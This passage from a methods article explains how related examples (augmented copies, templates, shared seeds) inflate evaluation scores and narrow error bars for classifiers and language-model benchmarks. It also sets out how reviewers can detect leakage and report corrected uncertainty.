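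More copies would hardly help, because a family's effective size approaches 1/ρ as it grows. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies the same limit to repeated answers from a language model. Here the limit is 1.25 per photograph, so 200 photographs and their copies can never be equivalent to more than 250 independent photographs. To reduce the standard error to 1 point, the developer would need 900 photographs without copies, or 756 with four copies each.

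Measured correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured a correlation of about 0.74 for one small model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of templated mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the median correlation between tasks from the same project was only 0.034. The correlation also varied between the AI systems that attempted those tasks, so a value measured for one model may not apply to another.

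### Calculating the error from the scores

The design effect requires an estimate of ρ, and the simple formula assumes families of equal size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which needs neither:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, n the number of examples, s_ic the score on example i in family c, and s̄ the average score. The three sums run over all families and, within each family, over all pairs of different examples. A pair's product is positive if both scores are above average or both are below it, and negative if one is above and the other below. The standard error grows when a model tends to get whole families right or wrong, because the positive products then outweigh the negative ones. If scores within families are uncorrelated, the products roughly cancel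 and leave the ordinary standard error.

Suppose the classifier gets all five versions of 180 photographs right and all five versions of the other 20 wrong. The average is 0.9, so each pair in a correct family contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and each pair in an incorrect family contributes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A family of five has 20 ordered pairs, so the sum is 180 × 20 × 0.01 + 20 × 20 × 0.81 = 360. Dividing by 1,000² gives 0.00036. Adding SE², which is 0.00009, and taking the square root gives 0.021, or 2.1 points. This matches the standard error for 200 independent photographs, as expected, because the copies add no information.

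Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 |

The design effect is the square of the last column. For MGSM it is about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions are equivalent to roughly 700 independent ones, and the correlation between translations of the same problem is about 0.28.

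The developer can instead resample whole families, which also works for scores such as F1, where the formula above doesn't apply. The developer draws 200 families at random, with all their members, from the 200 in the validation set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. The developer calculates the score on this set, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how language models respond to AI-generated scams, did this 10,000 times with 20 families of scenarios. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free Python function for it.

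Resampling whole groups changes the error bars but not the score. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) resampled 29 base tasks but kept the same weights on the individual test cases. The correction is sometimes small. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compared research ideas from four language models, resampling whole groups of related comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and did not change the ranking of the models.

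### When there are few families

Clustered standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, which says that an average of many independent quantities roughly follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many specialised benchmarks are too small for this approximation. They simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies and checked how often each method's intervals contained the true accuracy. When the questions were grouped into families, intervals from both the clustered formula and an ordinary bootstrap that ignored the families missed the true accuracy too often.

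They prefer a Bayesian model in which each family has its own accuracy. The family accuracies scatter around the overall accuracy θ, and a second unknown, d, determines how tightly. In this model ρ = 1/(1 + d), so the birds' ρ of 0.8 corresponds to d = 0.25. The program draws many pairs of θ and d from broad starting distributions and weights each pair by the probability it gives to the observed number of right answers in every family. The interval covers the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ.

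In the simulations, this was the only method whose intervals contained the true value about as often as they should at every size. But Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model they fitted, which guarantees good results on average. When they changed the distribution of true accuracies, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones and often did better. It's less clear how well the model would do on real families whose accuracies are distributed differently.

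Qiu's experiment confirms with real data that a small number of families causes trouble. He repeatedly drew 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from different numbers of templates and compared each score with the score on the whole collection:

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score | Intervals from resampling templates that did |
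|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, the ordinary interval missed the true score about half the time, and resampling templates only partly corrected this. The first row is above 95% because the draws used up much of the collection, which reduced chance variation. On SWE-bench, resampled intervals for 40 tasks from two projects contained the true score 53% of the time. With a single project they never did, because there were no other projects to resample. A Bayesian interval from a single family would have to rely mainly on the starting assumptions about d.

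Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and multiplying the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. In tests with concentrated samples, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. It worked less well for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was as low as 76%. Collecting more families is a better solution, because at the measured correlation, going from five to ten problems per template reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

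### DiagnosticIQ

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated the multiple-choice questions in *DiagnosticIQ*, a benchmark on industrial maintenance, from 118 rules written by engineers. Each rule describes sensor readings that indicate a fault, and the model has to choose a suitable inspection or repair. A rule can apply to several combinations of readings, and each combination yields more questions. The main part of the benchmark has 5,180 questions, about 44 per rule.

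De Silva and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.896 between questions from the same rule. That gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130, hardly more than the number of rules. When they compared models by their accuracy on each rule, no two of the four closest leading models differed significantly. For the top two, the p-value was 0.51, up from a still nonsignificant 0.15 when every question counted as independent. Claude Opus 4.6 had appeared to have a clear lead in a separate rating based on head-to-head comparisons, but the error bars for that rating came from resampling questions instead of rules.

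The effective sample size was probably closer to 500. Models scored exactly 0% or 100% on a rule only 7.3% of the time, whereas with a correlation of about 0.9 they would usually get nearly all of a rule's questions right or nearly all of them wrong. Accuracy also varied between rules about half as much as such a correlation implies. The intervals De Silva and colleagues calculated from rule averages were 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which implies a design effect of about 10. The figure of 0.896 may instead measure the reliability of a rule's average over some 44 questions, which is much higher than the correlation between two single questions. Their conclusion about the leading models still holds, because the tests on rule averages don't use this figure.

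### Comparing two models on the same examples

A comparison of two models on the same examples depends on the correlation between the differences in their scores. If both classifiers fail on the same blurred kingfisher, that family of images raises ρ for each classifier but adds nothing to the difference between their scores. *Who Gets Named* therefore warns against widening the error bars on such comparisons by the design effect for a single model's score. Miller's formula works here if the difference between the two models' scores on each example replaces the single score.

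Allowing for families can still make a comparison less certain. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For each of the nine gaps between adjacent models, he calculated whether a test of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. Four gaps were too small when he treated questions as independent, and six were too small when he treated each subject as a family.

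Whether subjects should count as families depends on what would change in a new version of the test. If the new version would have the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, the differences between subjects don't make the score uncertain. Qiu showed this with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. When the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied from draw to draw, ordinary intervals were much too narrow, and the design effect corrected them. When he fixed the mix, ordinary intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. Templates and photographs should count as families because a new validation set would contain new ones.

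### Safety tests built from templates

Safety tests often contain many prompts from a few templates, and a developer may want to cite a result with no harmful replies as evidence of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the design effect to such tests, assuming for illustration a correlation within templates of ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1.9 with ten prompts per template and 3.4 with 25. In the second case, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts.

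Correlation makes it easier for an unsafe model to produce no harmful replies by luck, because its failures cluster in a few templates that the test may not include. Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the usual formula for independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model, the same kind that Bowyer and colleagues use. The choice can matter. Suppose a model replies harmfully to 1% of prompts and the test has 520 prompts, ten from each of 52 templates, with ρ = 0.1. The chance of seeing no harmful reply is:

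| Calculation | Chance of no harmful reply |
|---|---|
| Treating all 520 prompts as independent | 0.5% |
| Beta-binomial model | 2.6% |
| Treating the test as 274 independent prompts (520/1.9) | 6.4% |

Several replies to one prompt also form a family. Kaur notes that Claude 2 answered each of 328 prompts five times, and that Anthropic's report on the model counted four prompts with a harmful reply. Those figures give the harm rate per prompt but not per reply.

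### When variants are worth having

Variants of one seed add little precision to an accuracy score, but they can measure consistency, which is how often a model gives the same result on different versions of one example. A validation set with only one version of each example can't measure this. At 90% accuracy and ρ = 0.8, the bird classifier would be right about one version of a photograph and wrong about the other in 3.6% of pairs.

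De Silva and colleagues reworded a harder set of DiagnosticIQ questions, each with ten answer options. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 59% on the original questions and 60% on the reworded ones, but it got both versions right for only 48% of questions. No model did so for more than 51.5%. These lower figures matter more to a technician who needs the same correct advice however a question is phrased.

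Variants are also an efficient way to measure the effect of an alteration. To test whether mirroring confuses the bird classifier, the developer could compare its accuracy on 200 originals with its accuracy on their mirror images. The difference would have a standard error of 1.3 points at ρ = 0.8, compared with 3.0 points if the mirrored images came from 200 other photographs. The correlation that makes copies nearly useless for estimating accuracy reduces the error here, because both versions of a photograph are about equally hard to recognise and the comparison removes that shared difficulty.

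## Checking a reported score for shared seeds

A reviewer who suspects that related examples inflated a score can start with checks that take minutes and move on to ones that take days of computing. Which checks the reviewer can run depends on whether the authors supply only the paper, the data and split as well, or also the code.

### What the text can settle

The most useful number in the paper is the number of examples the authors had when they split the data. If it exceeds the number of originals, some of the examples are copies. A paper that randomly splits the 15,000 lung images of LC25000 fails this check, because those images come from only 750 originals.

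If the paper doesn't give the number of held-out examples, its confusion matrix may. This table counts the right and wrong answers for each class, so its entries add up to that number. If a fifth of the thousand bird photographs were held out, the total should be 200, and a matrix that adds up to 1,000 must include copies. The total for a single class can also reveal added examples. The preterm-birth database has 38 early births and 262 births at term, so one full round of cross-validation should produce 38 predictions for early births. If the matrix has 262 for early births, it includes artificial examples, and the authors probably made them before splitting the data.

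The reviewer also needs to know whether the images were split before or after augmentation. "We augmented the images and split them 80/20" may give the order of the steps or may just list them. Augmenting first can still be sound if the split is by family, with each original and its copies kept in the same set. Even when the split comes first, the validation set may not be independent, because the originals may be related to one another.

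Sometimes a paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether its training and test sets share seeds. *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* examines a collection of 43 pictures labelled monkeypox, 47 chickenpox, 17 measles and 54 normal skin, which its makers gathered from the web. They reported 97% accuracy in telling monkeypox from chickenpox and 88% in telling it from everything else. They didn't say in their paper how they had split the pictures or whether they had kept augmented copies out of the test set. The critics asked for the code but didn't get it.

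Arithmetic gives only a hint here. The first task had 90 originals. If a fifth of them, or 18, were held out for testing, one mistake would give 94.4% and no mistakes would give 100%, so a single test could not give 97%. The makers may have held out a different share, averaged several runs or tested on copies.

The critics then tried something else. They covered the lesions with rectangles and trained the same type of network on the result. It scored 94% and 91%, so the pictures can be told apart without the disease being visible. That is good evidence against the classifier as a diagnostic tool, but it doesn't show whether copies crossed the split. (The rectangles may also have given something away, since their number and position follow the lesions.)

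Some errors can't be found by reading the paper alone. Kapoor and Narayanan of Princeton University examined 12 papers on predicting civil war that came with complete code and data. Four had leakage that was not visible in the text, and these were the four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression.

### Comparing the two sides of the split

A reviewer who has the data can find each held-out example's nearest neighbour in the training set and measure how similar the two are. These similarities are easier to interpret alongside a baseline, measured the same way from examples that can't have relatives in training, such as photographs from an unconnected source. A cluster of near-perfect matches among the held-out examples that is absent from the baseline is strong evidence of shared seeds.

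The comparison should cover the answers as well as the inputs. Grynets and colleagues, who studied the agent that translates Oracle code into PostgreSQL, found that 141 of the 236 distinct reference answers in their test set also occurred in training. They then wrote six checks that compare each pair of the training, validation and test sets by the references' identifiers and by their text, and the old split fails all six.

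The next step is to rescore the model on the held-out examples that have no relative in training. Grynets and colleagues did this from saved outputs, without running the model again. The scores measure agreement with the reference:

| System | All 367 test snippets | 264 with a reference also in training | 103 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without memory | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.146 |
| Agent with memory of earlier translations | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.148 |
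| Copying the nearest training answer | 0.222 | 0.267 | 0.109 |
| Returning the Oracle code unchanged | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.123 |

On the 103 snippets without a shared reference, the gain from memory, averaged over documentation families, falls from 0.015 to 0.002 (95% interval −0.008 to 0.011). The gain could also have fallen because the remaining examples were harder. However, the agent without memory used no training data, so it could not have benefited from the leak, and it scored about the same on both groups. This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation.

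According to the agent's records, the references leaked through its memory. The memory stored the agent's own translations of training snippets, not the references, but a translation could come close to its reference. In the agent's most elaborate version, only one of 311 stored translations had passed the study's checks by the end of training. The program supplied that translation as a good example for 356 of the 367 test snippets. The three test snippets that gained most all had the same reference as the training snippet behind that translation, and their scores rose from at most 0.16 to at least 0.64.

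Rescoring can only account for related examples that have been identified. The 103 snippets share no reference with the training set, but many come from the same documentation families as the training data.

### A program that only copies

The third row of the table comes from a program that uses no language model. For each test snippet, it finds the training snippet with the most similar Oracle code, based on shared words with rare words weighted more heavily, and returns that snippet's reference. It scored 0.222, while the best language-model system scored 0.163. For 47 snippets, it returned exactly the right reference.

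For a classifier, the equivalent is a nearest-neighbour model. The reviewer can write one in a few lines of code and run it without the authors' model.

If a copying program scores higher than the model, the model's score is not evidence that it learned anything beyond what copying achieves. That doesn't show that the model copied. The agent without memory had nothing to copy from, and it scored below the program because the test rewarded copying more than translating.

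A high copying score doesn't prove leakage by itself, since new cases may resemble old ones. On the symptom profiles, copying reached 95% even though no augmented copy had crossed the split. A change in the score after the data are split differently is more informative. When Grynets and colleagues grouped the data by reference, the score fell from 0.222 to 0.119, and exact matches fell from 47 to none. The score of a program that returned a random training reference hardly changed, from 0.087 to 0.078, so the new test set was not simply harder to match.

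A low copying score is weak evidence that the training and validation sets share no seeds, because the program finds only the related images that its similarity measure can detect. For example, a neural network may recognise a mirrored image of a kingfisher that a pixel comparison misses.

Running a program that does nothing is also a useful check. In a separate set of tests, Grynets and colleagues compared the behaviour of translated code with Oracle's. An empty script matched Oracle exactly on 11 of 20 items, because Oracle raises no error on those 11, while the real agent matched it on only one. The fault lies in the measure, not the split, so a reviewer who blamed every implausible result on leakage would miss it.

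### Rerunning the code on labels with no signal

A reviewer who has the code can run the whole pipeline on data that contain nothing to learn. In the bird example, the reviewer would shuffle the species labels among the thousand original photographs, then make the copies, split, train and score as the paper did. Each copy inherits its photograph's random label. A sound pipeline should score about as well as guessing, but the score will be far higher if copies of the same photograph end up on both sides of the split, as it was when random data were oversampled before splitting.

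The reviewer has to shuffle the labels by family. If the reviewer shuffles them over the 5,000 finished files instead, copies of the same photograph get different labels, so memorising one copy no longer helps with the others and the leaky pipeline passes. In their October 2026 guide to validation, Baygin and colleagues recommend more generally that labels be shuffled by independent unit and the complete pipeline retrained for every shuffle.

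Researchers often turn such shuffles into a p-value. If B shuffles give b scores at least as high as the real one, then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

so 4 such scores in 999 shuffles give p = 0.005. That number is the wrong one for finding leakage. Suppose the real labels give an AUC of 0.99 and the shuffled ones always give about 0.95. The p-value is tiny, yet the pipeline is badly broken. The reviewer should look at whether the shuffled scores centre on chance.

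A score well above chance shows that something is wrong, though not necessarily a shared seed. Baygin and colleagues give a constructed example with 60 cases and random labels in which accuracy reached 93.3% even though there were no copies. The program had used all the labels to choose its input variables before cross-validation. When it chose them inside each fold instead, accuracy fell to 51.7%.

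Several faults can remain even when a model scores at chance after the labels are shuffled. Shuffling breaks the link between the label and any input that gives the answer away, so the test can't detect such an input. It also can't detect patterns from a single generator that run through both sides of the split. Shuffling LC25000 by original image requires first working out which files came from the same original.

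### Retraining under a group split

The check that takes the most computation is to train the model many times under both the paper's split and a group split, then compare the scores in pairs. Each pair should use the same random seed and the same amount of training data, and the reviewer should choose the settings separately for each split. One pair is not enough, because the satellite-image comparison gave opposite results with different random seeds.

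A clear drop shows that the original score depended on relatives in training, which makes it wrong only if future cases will lack them.

How a reviewer averages the scores can change the result. When Grynets and colleagues reran their agent on the split grouped by reference, memory seemed to raise the average score per snippet from 0.149 to 0.178, a larger gain than in the original study. But 88% of that gain came from one reference, shared by 42 of the 374 test snippets. When each of the 118 references counted equally, the gain was 0.005, which was not clearly different from zero.

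Before reading such a result as zero, the reviewer should work out how large a difference the test could have detected. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% level, it is about

2.8 × s / √G

where G is the number of families and s is the standard deviation of the difference between families. With s = 0.069 and G = 118, the answer is 0.018. The rerun could therefore have detected the gain of 0.02 that Grynets and colleagues had set as the smallest worth having, but not reliably the 0.015 that they first reported. It makes the original gain doubtful without excluding it. The rerun also says little about what a working memory could do, because none of the 301 training attempts passed the checks.

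Repeated splits of one dataset overlap, so an ordinary t-test on the paired scores is far too confident. For two models scored on the same splits, Baygin and colleagues recommend a correction by Nadeau and Bengio:

t = d̄ / √[ (1/R + n_test/n_train) × s_d² ]

Here d̄ is the average difference over R splits, s_d is the standard deviation of the differences, and n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. In their example, 50 differences from repeated ten-fold cross-validation average 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary test gives p = 0.000055 and the corrected test gives p = 0.091. The correction is only a rough guide for comparing two ways of splitting, where the test sets differ.

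### Why a small change doesn't clear the split

When the group split lowers the score by half a point, the simplest explanation is that few examples had relatives in training, but the groups may be wrong. If the identifiers miss half the families, relatives end up in both training and validation under either split and inflate both scores. Baygin and colleagues warn that grouping prevents overlap only for the identifiers someone has declared. In the brain-scan audit, for example, removing near-copies still left patients with scans on both sides of the split.

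A small change in score may also mean that the model couldn't use the relatives, or was already so accurate that they could add little. The split is still faulty in either case, and a more flexible model or a harder task could reveal the fault. In E-Waste-Bench, copied label errors seem to have cancelled the benefit of copied correct labels. A small change does support the narrower claim that this model's score on this task depends little on the relatives the reviewer identified.

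### What an author should report

An author can spare reviewers most of this work. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist of 32 items that 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. Authors who follow it must report the number of individuals as well as rows, the number of samples from each class in each part of the split, and every transformation of the raw data. They must also explain how they handled duplicates and dependencies between the training and test sets.

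*REFORMS* also asks for the data, the code and a script that reproduces every result. A promise to share them later is a poor substitute. Kapoor and colleagues cite a survey of 1,792 papers that promised data on request, of which 1,669 provided none.

Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheets require authors to argue that their results are free of leakage, with separate questions about duplicates, dependencies and processing before the split. Kapoor and Narayanan think the sheets would have exposed the leakage in all four civil-war papers. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that a wrong answer may give reviewers false confidence.

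Baygin and colleagues pair each of their 14 items with a warning sign, such as "10-fold CV" with no mention of the independent unit. A warning sign calls for an explanation or a new analysis, but it doesn't prove the result invalid. The list also covers how many times a study's authors opened the test set. Baygin and colleagues advise completing the list before the final test and saving the fold identifiers and held-out predictions. If the study's authors also add a family identifier to each prediction, a reviewer can rescore the unrelated examples and compute valid error bars without training a model.

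Augmented or synthetic data call for a few more facts: the number of seeds, the number of descendants per seed, the generator and prompts, the leakage rate with the similarity measure behind it, and the score of the copying program. For the bird classifier, with invented results, the whole statement fits in a paragraph:

> We collected 1,000 photographs, each on a separate occasion, and found no duplicates. We assigned 800 to training and 200 to validation, then made four augmented copies of each training photograph. No validation photograph has a copy or a known relative in training. The classifier labelled 80% of the 200 validation photographs correctly (95% interval 74–86%), compared with 31% when we gave each the label of its nearest training image. We used the validation set once, after fixing all settings. The code, family identifiers and individual predictions accompany this paper.
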